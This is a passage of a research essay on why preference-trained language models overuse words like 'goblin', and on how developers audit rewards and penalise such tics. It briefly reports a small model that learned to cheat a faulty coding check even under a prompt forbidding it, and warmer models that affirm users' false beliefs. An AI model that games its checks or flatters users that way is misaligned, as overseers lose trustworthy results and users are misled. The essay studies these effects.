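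We would also expect a parallel rise if some other reward, applied to every response, favoured the words. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a run.

People without access to the rewards had much less evidence. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 with short questions, each asked ten times per model. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. When the question was about fantasy and adventure, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins, once each. The post interprets these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause. But the questions left little room for metaphors, and none of the tests used the Nerdy prompt. The samples were also small. A word that appears in 1%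 of responses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of ten.

### The feedback loop

OpenAI describes a loop that could spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality. The Nerdy reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring responses mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often during training. Developers then reuse some of its responses as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, and the model trained on them becomes more likely to mention goblins, whatever personality the user has chosen.

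When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

An independent experiment gives some idea of how easily such a habit spreads between prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models by SFT on responses that always included "goblin", using a different system prompt for each model. After training under a prompt called Playful Mentor, the rate of goblin responses was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under other prompts, so the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. It spread much further from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". A Llama model trained with that prompt mentioned goblins in 60.1% of responses under it and 50.5% under the others.

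The gap also depended on earlier training. It averaged 63.5 points when a model was trained to mention goblins under a particular prompt, but 4.8 points when the model had learned to mention them with no system prompt before that training. Much of this reduction is unsurprising, because the earlier training had already taught the model to use the word generally. But the same thing would happen in OpenAI's loop if goblins entered the SFT examples for ordinary conversations.

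These results make the loop plausible and suggest that a habit learned under a playful prompt need not spread far by itself. But they come from SFT, and reinforcement learning may spread habits differently. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model on coding problems with a faulty automatic check. After training, the model cheated the check in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt and in 42% to 55% under three other prompts, including one that forbade cheating.

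### The repairs and GPT-5.5

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often. The personality's prompt had accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, so removing it would be expected to reduce them even if the model itself had not changed. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing the creature words.

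GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

The recurrence shows that a habit learned under one prompt can persist after that prompt is removed. It's unclear whether the SFT examples caused the recurrence, because OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 also received the Nerdy reward during its own reinforcement learning.

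It is also unclear how well the repairs worked, because OpenAI does not appear to have published goblin counts for any model after GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists no test of word habits in its sections on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. Even a count of zero would not show which repair had worked, since OpenAI changed both the reward and the data.

### Comparing rewards within each task

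The central step of the audit can be written as a simple calculation. For each task t, take the responses that the model produced during training, divide them into those with the word and those without it, and subtract one average reward from the other:

d(t) = mean reward with the word − mean reward without it

Let D be the average of d(t) over all tasks that have responses both with and without the word. D estimates how much more reward the responses with the word receive. When training combines several reward signals, calculating D for each one shows which signals are higher for responses with the word.

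Comparing responses within a task prevents differences between tasks from distorting the result. Suppose that every response to a creative task scores 0.8 and every response to a technical one scores 0.3, whether or not it contains the word "goblin". If the word appears in 40 of 100 creative responses and two of 100 technical ones, responses with it average 0.78 and those without it average 0.49. Pooling all the responses would suggest that using the word raises the score by 0.29, although d(t) is zero for both tasks.

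A developer who uses GRPO already has suitable data, because the algorithm generates several responses for each task. But few tasks will have a response that contains a rare word. If a word occurs in one response in 1,000 and the model writes 16 responses per task, only about 1.6% of tasks will contain the word in any response, so an audit of 10,000 tasks would depend on about 160 of them. If rewards within a task have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of D is about 0.016. The audit could then easily miss a true difference of 0.03, even though a reward bonus of that size would eventually multiply the word's odds by about 4.5 with the KL penalty at β = 0.02.

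An audit that tests thousands of words also needs the multiple-testing corrections described earlier. OpenAI mostly avoided this problem because it already suspected two words.

OpenAI's 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, and it doesn't measure how large the difference was. At β = 0.02, a bonus of 0.005 would multiply the word's odds by only 1.3, while a bonus of 0.1 would multiply them by almost 150. Either bonus could produce the 76.2% figure.

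The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI doesn't give. The smallest number that fits the percentage is 21, with 16 of them positive. If the words had no effect on the reward and each dataset were equally likely to come out positive or negative, 16 or more positive results would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. With several hundred datasets, the same percentage would almost never occur by chance. But if the datasets share many prompts, they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

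OpenAI also left out how often the words appeared in the first place, how much weight the Nerdy reward had in training, and what produced its scores. Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's post mentions only a reward signal. The scores could have come from a reward model trained on people's choices, or from a language model instructed to look for a nerdy style. Their source affects whether the goblins can be treated as evidence about human preferences.

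### Testing the word with minimal edits

Responses with "goblin" may also be funnier, longer or richer in metaphors than those without it. OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to encourage playful language, so it could give goblin responses higher scores even if the word itself had no effect.

The association alone may still make the word spread, because reinforcement learning also reinforces tokens that did not contribute to a high score. But a developer who wants to repair the reward needs to know which feature of the text it favours. If it favours playful metaphors in general, penalising "goblin" might lead the model to use "troll" instead. OpenAI says the reward was particularly high for metaphors with creatures, and the raccoons and pigeons fit that description.

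A more direct test is to change only the word in a response and score it again. A developer could take a response with the sentence "There is a little goblin in your configuration file" and write two other versions, one with "a loose thread" in place of "a little goblin" and one with "an error". If the goblin and loose-thread versions get similar scores, both above the error version, the reward model favours metaphors. If the goblin version scores higher than the loose-thread version, the reward model favours something more specific. Repeating this over several hundred responses would give an average effect for each change.

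Any edit can lower the score by making a sentence slightly more awkward. Making similar edits to words that nobody suspects would help test for this, as would inserting "goblin" into responses that lack it. If deleting "goblin" lowers the score and inserting it raises the score by a similar amount, awkwardness is a less likely explanation.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this kind of test for text classifiers, which assign each text to a category. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a suspicious pattern while preserving their meaning. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and another language model checked that the correct category had not changed. Ravuru and Srivastava then measured how far the classifier's prediction had moved. A person reviewed 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct category.

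The test changed some conclusions that the data alone would have suggested. The classifiers had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second were much more likely to be contradictions, with an odds ratio of 10, yet neither classifier measurably relied on this pattern. The test used only 27 edited pairs for this pattern, so it could have missed a modest effect. The evidence was stronger for several patterns that only one classifier used, even though both had learned from the same data. By analogy, two reward models trained on the same preferences might treat "goblin" differently.

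Edits still can't perfectly isolate the effect of a word. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that a rewrite may change other properties of the text, and that their method often removes several patterns at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each. This is much less of a problem when an edit replaces a single noun than when it rewrites a whole metaphor.

Researchers have begun to apply edits to reward models as well. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model proposed reasons for the scores that one reward model gave to 50 pairs of responses. The researchers used edits to filter these reasons down to six possible biases, which they used to retrain reward models.

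### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The goblin audit began with a suspected word, but a reward model can also be searched without one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 about 256,000.

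The rankings varied considerably. One model put "love" and "wonder" near the top, while another from the same developer put "freedom" first. Both gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", although nothing in the question called for that. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses in the training data.

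They also tested whether common words receive higher scores, using the same question with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". The table gives the number of reward models, out of ten, in which a word's score rose significantly with its frequency in English.

| Question asks for | Frequency alone | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| the best thing | 10 | 2 |
| the greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
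| the worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Controlling for sentiment means comparing words that are about equally positive or negative. Positive words tend to be more common in English and are better answers to a question about the best thing, which accounts for much of the apparent preference for common words in the first two rows. When the question is about the worst thing, negative words are better answers, but they tend to be rarer, which partly masks the preference for common words. Controlling for sentiment therefore makes that preference slightly clearer.

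Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from the base models on which developers build reward models. This fits the typicality bias described earlier, in which raters favour text to which a base model assigns high probability. But the typicality study involved human raters, whereas a reward model could inherit a preference for common words even if no rater shares it.

Like typicality bias, a preference for common words doesn't by itself explain why models overuse rare ones such as "goblin". But the preference is only an average tendency, and individual rare words can still score highly. The model that gave "love" a high score also gave a very high score to "sonder", ranking it above "HOPE" and "JOY". The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Christian and colleagues also found that it was one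 of the few words that scored well as both the best thing and the worst thing. When a word scores well for opposite questions, its reward may well have little to do with its meaning.

Such a reward may not make a language model overuse "sonder", because reward models learn from full responses and their scores for one-word answers may not carry over to longer text. A scan could instead try every token at every position in an ordinary response, but for a 300-token response and a vocabulary of 128,000, that would take over 38 million scores. Finding suspicious words by counting them or comparing next-token probabilities, then testing those words with edits, takes far less computation.

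### Searching preference data

Another approach is to look for patterns in the preferences a reward model might learn from. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first part of UNMASK to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses to the same prompts. A language model read batches of examples without seeing which responses were chosen, and proposed surface patterns as short programs, such as a check for more than three bullet points. The researchers ran each program on the whole dataset and kept patterns that were significantly associated with being chosen or rejected after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and that passed again on examples they had set aside.

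The table shows some of the patterns that survived in different parts of the benchmark. The odds ratio compares the odds of the stated outcome for responses with and without the pattern.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Associated outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | "In summary," | rejected | 4.9 |
| Safety | Apologetic words, such as "sorry" | chosen | 25.5 |
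| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | chosen | 2.8 |
| Factuality | "renowned", "notable" and similar adjectives | rejected | 1.6 |
| Ties | Bulleted list with fewer than ten words | chosen | 4.4 |

Without any hint about what to look for, UNMASK found length, formatting and refusal phrases, all of which earlier research had linked to preferences or reward models. It found much less about individual words. Most of the surviving patterns were structural, and none of the 95 candidates in the part called Precise IF survived. The method can only test patterns that the language model proposes and that a short program can detect, so it would miss any word the model did not propose.

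Some of the associations may be appropriate. An apology often accompanies a refusal, and refusing may be the right response to a dangerous request. The phrase about solving a problem step by step could be a habit of whichever model wrote the better solutions. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on this data, so the results show only what a reward model could learn from these preferences. RewardBench 2 is also a test set, and training data may have different patterns.

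### When a word's value depends on context

The table also shows how much a feature's value depends on the task. Responses with heavy formatting tend to be rejected in Focus, while responses with headings tend to be chosen in Factuality. The same is true of words. "Goblin" belongs in a fantasy story and "frog" in an answer about amphibians, and in Christian and colleagues' scans, changing "best" to "worst" in the question turned many good answers into bad ones.

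Because of this, an average over all tasks can hide a reward that causes overuse. Suppose "goblin" adds 0.2 to the reward in casual conversations, which make up 30% of tasks, and subtracts 0.1 in other tasks. The average effect is −0.01, so an audit of all tasks together would find no reason for the word to spread. Suppose also that the word starts in 1% of responses to both kinds of task. Under the formula for the optimum, with β = 0.05, it would reach about 36% of casual responses and fall to 0.14% of the others. Across all tasks, its rate would rise from 1% to almost 11%.

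Calculating the difference separately for each type of task and each system prompt would reveal this, but each group would contain fewer uses of the word. OpenAI had a good idea of where to look because it had found that mentions of goblins were concentrated under one personality.

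## When is a shift an error?

A developer who knows which reward made a word more common still has to decide whether to change that reward. A word is overused only relative to some standard, and there are at least four standards a developer could choose.

| Standard | What a developer would correct | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Unintended changes since pretraining | The base model's habits depend on its training text |
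| Human writing of the same genre | Words and patterns that people use at a different rate | Someone has to choose the people and the genre |
| Paid raters' preferences | Habits that raters mark down | Raters may want something different from users |
| Users' preferences | Habits that users dislike | Users disagree, and may like answers that mislead them |

These standards can lead to opposite corrections. Peng and colleagues found that DPO made the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y" more common in two families of open models, so a developer who used the base model as the standard would reduce its use. But most of the open checkpoints still used it less often than human writers do, so a developer who used human writing as the standard would increase its use in those checkpoints.

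### Why no standard is neutral

A base model's word frequencies depend on the text that its developers collected, so they are not a language model's natural state. Headings were far more common in Mahapatra's sample of the Pile than in the sample of Dolma, so base models trained on these two collections would probably format their text very differently. A base model may also have learned overused words from chatbot output, as Llama 3.1 8B Base may have done with "delve into". A developer who used that model as the standard would see no reason to reduce the phrase.

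Judging a model's word use against human writing requires choosing which human writing to compare it with. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compares chatbot conversations with film and television subtitles, coding help with StackExchange posts, and model-written essays with essays by American school students. These are reasonable choices, but people in films rarely give the kind of advice that chatbots do, such as whether to rent or buy a house.

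Users may not want human-like writing. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured human-like tone in over 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets and found that users liked responses with a more human-like tone less. Participants in its user study felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers longer and less informative, and that "I can imagine that feeling" could be misleading.

Raters and users also judge under different conditions. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), major companies employ full-time annotators to label preference data, while ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. The second method collects preferences from the people who use the answers, but they have no obligation to choose carefully.

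Even careful users can prefer an answer that is bad for them. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a critical review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated participants' behaviour made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the validating assistants more.

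### Whose preferences count?

Juzek and Ward call a model misaligned with a group when its output doesn't fit that group's opinions, values or expectations. By this definition, a model that overuses "delve" can be misaligned with users who complain about the word but aligned with the raters who rewarded it. They leave open whether developers should intervene.

The argument for putting users first is that raters are meant to represent them. If raters like a word that users find tiresome, the ratings have failed at their purpose, even if the raters were sincere.

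Criticism of "delve" has come mostly from the Global North, while many raters live in the Global South, where the models also have users. The argument for accepting the raters' preferences is that treating the critics' English as normal would favour one group of readers over another. Juzek and Ward note that language change has mostly spread from North to South, and that preference training partly reverses this. But they point out that the raters are in precarious jobs and have little power.

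This argument needs evidence that the words reflect raters' own taste. Juzek and Ward's experiment found at most a slight preference, which could be due to chance. And if raters choose "delve" at work because they are skimming and take it as a sign of quality, they may not want it in answers to their own questions.

Overuse could also be ordinary language change happening faster. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived, so training may have spread younger people's preferences faster than usual. If so, objecting to "delve" is a bit like objecting to any other new usage. Juzek and Ward say further research is needed to separate the effects of age, location, dialect and the rating task. Even if the direction of change is ordinary, the change may be unusually large, as the steep rise of "underscore" in their Llama comparison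 suggests.

A developer might instead regard style as a product choice, much as a newspaper has a house style. Wu and colleagues describe two examples from September 2026. Anthropic used its release page for Claude Opus 5.5 to respond to complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon, and OpenAI addressed stock terminology and awkward phrasing in a note on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Both companies described what they wanted to improve and gave selected examples, so these sources don't establish how much the models changed.

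If a company deliberately chooses a style, the resulting shift is not an artefact. But that choice doesn't determine how a model will produce the style. OpenAI wanted a playful Nerdy personality and got a model that talked about goblins. A company can also misjudge what it has released. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too validating, a problem that its standard evaluations and preference signals had not revealed.

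### What readers prefer

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and general readers disagreed sharply about model prose. Writers trained in MFA programmes (American graduate degrees in creative writing) and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, followed the same instructions to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing which a human had written.

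The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The table shows how often readers judged the model's passage better written.

| Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | about 27% | 58% |
| General | about 57% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted models are reconstructed from odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio is the odds that a model's passage wins divided by the odds that a human's wins, so it is the square of the model's odds.

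Typical model style seems to explain part of the trained readers' dislike. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. With prompted models, trained readers were less likely to choose a passage the detector rated as machine-like, while general readers did not penalise such passages. Measurable features of style, especially clichés, accounted for about 16% of the effect on trained readers. A developer who followed the trained readers would therefore remove clichés that general readers apparently don't mind.

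General readers also disagreed with one another, so an average preference among users can obscure very different tastes. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement on writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

Other studies also find that experts and lay readers judge model writing differently. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to that of prompted models 82.7% of the time, while lay judges had no clear preference. Lay judges often said they chose a passage because it flowed well or was easier to follow. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists six earlier studies, in which average readers tended to favour the models and literary experts tended to favour professional writers.

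None of this means that general readers enjoy overused words. The passages differed in many other ways, and someone who compares a few short passages may not notice a phrase that would annoy them after a month of daily use.

### Whether readers understand

There is more reason to call a habit an error if it makes text harder to understand than if some readers merely dislike it. Clark and colleagues looked for habits that make text harder to understand in nine recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and in five smaller open models. They collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays, with another language model playing the user in the conversations and coding sessions. They counted constructions that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty.

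| Construction | Example | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The sentence omits a word that marks the clause |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader must reinterpret the noun |
| Thing as the subject of a verb for living beings | a conversation "eating its own tail" | The verb normally needs a person or animal |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It may be unclear which nouns belong together |
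| Related words far apart | a subject separated from its verb by a long list | The reader must remember the first word for longer |
| Rare word combinations | "verified red" | Unpredictable words take longer to read |

Some content needs unusual wording. To check for this, Clark and colleagues used a translation program to turn every sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but roughly keeps the meaning. If a construction becomes rarer after translation, the model probably had a simpler way to say the same thing.

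For almost all the recent models, the translated version had fewer rare word combinations. It usually also had fewer nouns used as verbs, fewer inanimate subjects with verbs for living beings, and fewer relative clauses without "that". All nine recent models used rare combinations and these inanimate subjects more often than the students did in their essays. In conversation, most of the models also put related words further apart than they were in the subtitles, and used stacked nouns and relative clauses without "that" more often.

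Translation changed text from the two Llama models and the base and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 the least, while Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, resembled the recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 measures of difficulty, and in eight cases their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. This suggests that a newer model's text isn't necessarily harder to read.

The study's main weakness is that nobody tested whether people understood the texts less well. The human baselines for rare combinations and inanimate subjects also come only from school essays, so part of the gap may reflect differences between adolescent and adult writing. Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, whoever wrote the original, but this can't easily explain the differences between models because every model's text went through the same translation.

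Clark and colleagues suspect that some of these habits come from RLVR, which can reward a correct answer without rewarding clear prose. They used GRPO to train a small Qwen model to turn event descriptions into sentences, with a penalty of λ for each token. Both "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" were correct, but the first is one token shorter, so at the optimum the penalty multiplies its odds by exp(λ/β). With β = 0.04, the multiplier is about 1.3 at λ = 0.01 and 12 at λ = 0.1.

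Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model omit "that" over 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on. It also omitted the word more often in similar constructions outside the training data, such as "sure that". With neither penalty, some runs always chose the shorter forms and others never did, so a strong habit can also arise by chance. The experiment shows that a length penalty can cause this kind of compression, but not that one caused it in commercial models.

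Other findings on how hard models' writing is to read vary with the task. *Not too long do read* (2025) applied seven readability formulas to very short summaries of scientific papers, and the models' summaries scored as harder to read than both human summaries and the original abstracts on all seven. But in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific backgrounds favoured a model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. The models in the second study had instructions to simplify, so a model that writes densely by default may still write plainly on request.

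### When model words enter human speech

A model's word use can also affect people who are not reading its output. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied whether people had begun, in conversation, to use words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of speech from 824,634 podcast episodes, screened to exclude scripted speech.

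A synthetic control estimates how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. It is a weighted combination of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, chosen so that its frequency matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The table gives the difference between the actual share of episodes with "delve" and this estimate.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
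|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology (p = 0.01) and weaker in education (p = 0.06). "Delve" then fell below its expected level, possibly because people had begun to associate it with chatbots. Other words, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls after its release, 13 of them clearly. Yakura and colleagues found no similar rise when they repeated the test with each of 28 earlier dates as the release date.

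They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary. The test came minutes after the game, so it provides little evidence of how long the effect lasts.

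Yakura and colleagues worry that human language could become more uniform because a very large number of people talk to a few companies' chatbots. They also ask whether associations and ways of thinking might spread unnoticed too, though their experiment tested only harmless synonyms. The words may also carry a stigma, so non-native speakers who use chatbots to write formal English could seem less competent once readers recognise the vocabulary.

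Others are less worried about people adopting words from language models. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng says he has caught himself using expressions such as "byte-identical" after working with coding agents. He finds this interesting and notes that many of the expressions are precise technical terms. People also pick up words from each other, and the effect in Yakura and colleagues' experiment was about as large as in studies of human conversation. The decline in the use of "delve" also shows that speakers can abandon a word. But it matters to those who worry about the concentration of influence that so many people are borrowing from the same few sources.

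The spread of these words also makes human writing a less stable standard. Suppose a model uses a word 20 times as often as people did in 2022. If people then use it 44% more, the ratio falls to about 14 even though the model hasn't changed. A developer can avoid this by keeping a baseline from before ChatGPT, but that baseline will gradually go out of date.

### Frequency, fit and false beliefs

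People disagree partly because they use word counts as evidence of different faults. Wu and colleagues propose measuring separately how often a word recurs, how well it fits its context and how much it distorts belief.

Recurrence is the share of responses that contain a pattern. Annotators assess fitness to context by reading those responses and deciding whether any use of the pattern was unnecessary or inappropriate. If a stock phrase appears in 40 of 100 responses, and is unwarranted in 25 and warranted in the other 15, its recurrence is 40% and its unwarranted rate is 25%.

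The unwarranted rate still depends on who the annotators are. For example, Zamaraeva and colleagues' two readers seldom agreed on which uses of "rather than" were annoying. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how much annotators agree and which cases remain unresolved.

Distortion of belief requires a different test, because a model can affirm a user's false belief without any stock phrases, or use one while correctly rejecting the belief. The review reports that Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they affirmed false beliefs more often. Affirming a false belief is an error even if the warm style is a deliberate product choice and users like it.

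The review covers models from eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and finds few comparable measurements of the newest ones. Most of the research is on older models, and the evidence on current ones is often personal accounts. One user found GPT-6 Astra's prose denser than that of earlier GPT models, and others found Opus 5.5 clearer than Opus 5, but most of these accounts don't include full prompts and outputs. Anthropic published an automated audit of excessive praise, agreement and apology, with about 4,000 investigations per model. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

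A model's name may not identify which version someone tested. On 25 September 2026, Xiaomi kept the name MiMo-V2.6-Pro when it replaced the service with a version that repeated tool calls less often, so measurements from the day before and the day after could describe different models.

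## Can measured shifts be fed back into the reward?

In theory, a developer can measure how often a model uses a word and reduce the reward for using it until the rate is right. No published system appears to carry out the whole process, from counting words to adjusting the reward, although researchers have built most of the parts.

The main obstacle is that a reward is given to a single response, but a word's frequency can only be measured across many. If a word should appear in 1% of responses and appears in 6%, nobody can say which of the responses containing it should be penalized. A developer could give every response in a group the same reward, based on how close the group's word rate is to the target. But GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average, so the model learns nothing when all the rewards are equal. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tried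 to get around this by splitting 256 responses to a prompt into four groups and comparing the groups' scores, but training this way did not reduce the error.

### A price for each use

A better solution is to measure the word's rate over many responses but apply the correction to each response separately. Let u(y) be the number of times response y contains the word, and let c be the target average of u(y). Among all models that meet the target, the developer wants the one that maximises the KL-penalised reward, J(π), described earlier.

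The method of Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for such problems, replaces the target with a price λ for each use. The reward becomes R(y) − λu(y), and the optimum has the same form as before:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp([R(y) − λu(y)] / β) / Z

Raising λ lowers the word's rate, so a program can find the right price during training. It counts the word in recent responses and updates the price:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured rate − c)

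The constant η sets how fast λ changes. If the target is only an upper limit, the program keeps λ at or above zero.

Take the earlier example of a word with a reward bonus of 0.096 and a base rate of 1%, and assume that it appears at most once per response. At β = 0.05, training would raise it to 6.5% of responses. With a price, training multiplies the word's odds by exp((0.096 − λ)/β), so λ = 0.096 cancels the bonus and restores the rate to 1%. For a target of 0.5%, the odds must fall to 0.497 times their value in the reference model:

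λ = 0.096 − 0.05 × ln 0.497 ≈ 0.131

| Target rate | λ at β = 0.05 | λ at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 0.5% | 0.131 | 0.110 |
| 0.1% | 0.212 | 0.142 |

A developer who knew the bonus could set the penalty λ by hand, but small errors matter. If λ is too low by 0.016, the word's odds end up 1.4 times as high as intended at β = 0.05, and 2.2 times as high at β = 0.02. Adjusting λ during training doesn't require knowing the bonus. It also works when training stops short of the optimum, because the adjustments are based on what the model actually writes.

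The final penalty per use of the word equals the KL-penalised reward that the developer gives up for each further use removed. A high penalty means that the reward model strongly rewards the word, but it doesn't show whether that reward is justified.

### Earlier work on target rates

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) solves the version of this problem that has no reward. Among models whose texts have chosen features at chosen average rates, it looks for the one closest to the original, as measured by KL divergence. A feature can be anything a program can check, such as whether a text contains a certain word. The solution is the formula above with R(y) set to zero, which multiplies the original probability of each text by an exponential factor that depends on the text's features.

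Before any training, they sample texts from the original model, weight each text by this factor, and adjust the factor until the weighted average meets the target. Then they train a model to match the resulting distribution.

The experiments used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A version trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. With a target of 50%, the method raised this to about 36%. Another run set targets for four groups of professions at once.

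| Profession | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Art | about 10% | 40% | 32% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

Sports is the closest case to an overused word, and the method closed 80% of the gap there. The single-word experiments are less relevant than they seem, because they required the word in every text instead of holding it at a low rate.

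Khalifa and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning. When the goal was very positive text, the model trained with the ordinary method wrote the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. The examples that Khalifa and colleagues list from their own method each appeared once. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) later uses the same framework and studies the effect of adding a baseline, a value subtracted from each sample's score to reduce noise in training.

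### Why one price suppresses legitimate uses

A single penalty λ multiplies the odds of the word by the same factor, exp(−λ/β), in every context. Suppose that 10% of prompts ask for fantasy stories. For these, the reference model mentions goblins in 20% of responses, and the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. For all other prompts, the reference model mentions goblins in 0.1% of responses, and the reward model adds a bonus of 0.096 when they appear. The table shows how often goblins are mentioned at the optimum with β = 0.05.

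| Price | Fantasy stories | Other responses | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| No price | 20% | 0.68% | 2.6% |
| 0.013 everywhere | 16% | 0.52% | 2.1% |
| 0.096 everywhere | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0 in stories, 0.096 elsewhere | 20% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

With a penalty of 0.013, the overall rate of the word "goblin" exactly matches the target. But about a fifth of the stories that should mention goblins no longer do, and the word is still five times too common in other responses. A penalty large enough to correct those responses removes goblins from most of the stories. Setting separate targets for the stories and the other responses solves both problems.

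Each target needs its own measurements. To estimate a rate of 1% with a standard error one tenth as large, a developer needs about 9,900 responses, and for a rate of 0.1%, about 100,000. This limits the developer to a few broad contexts or to reward adjustments that change slowly. Someone must also choose the targets, and so decide which standard to use. Even within one context, an adjustment doesn't distinguish apt uses of a word from lazy ones unless the reward model already scores them differently.

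### Rewarding variety within a group

Other methods compare the responses to a single prompt with one another. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) builds on GAPO, a 2025 method that sorts responses into categories and rewards the less common ones. With K categories, each response's reward is 1/K minus the share of the group in its category. If there are five categories and half the responses fall into one, each of those responses gets a reward of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

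An equal share for every category suits some choices but not words, because "the" should be much more common than "delve". MaD-RL therefore allows any target share in place of 1/K. It also derives alternative rewards from KL and JS divergence. Training with these rewards came closer to uneven targets than training with the simple difference.

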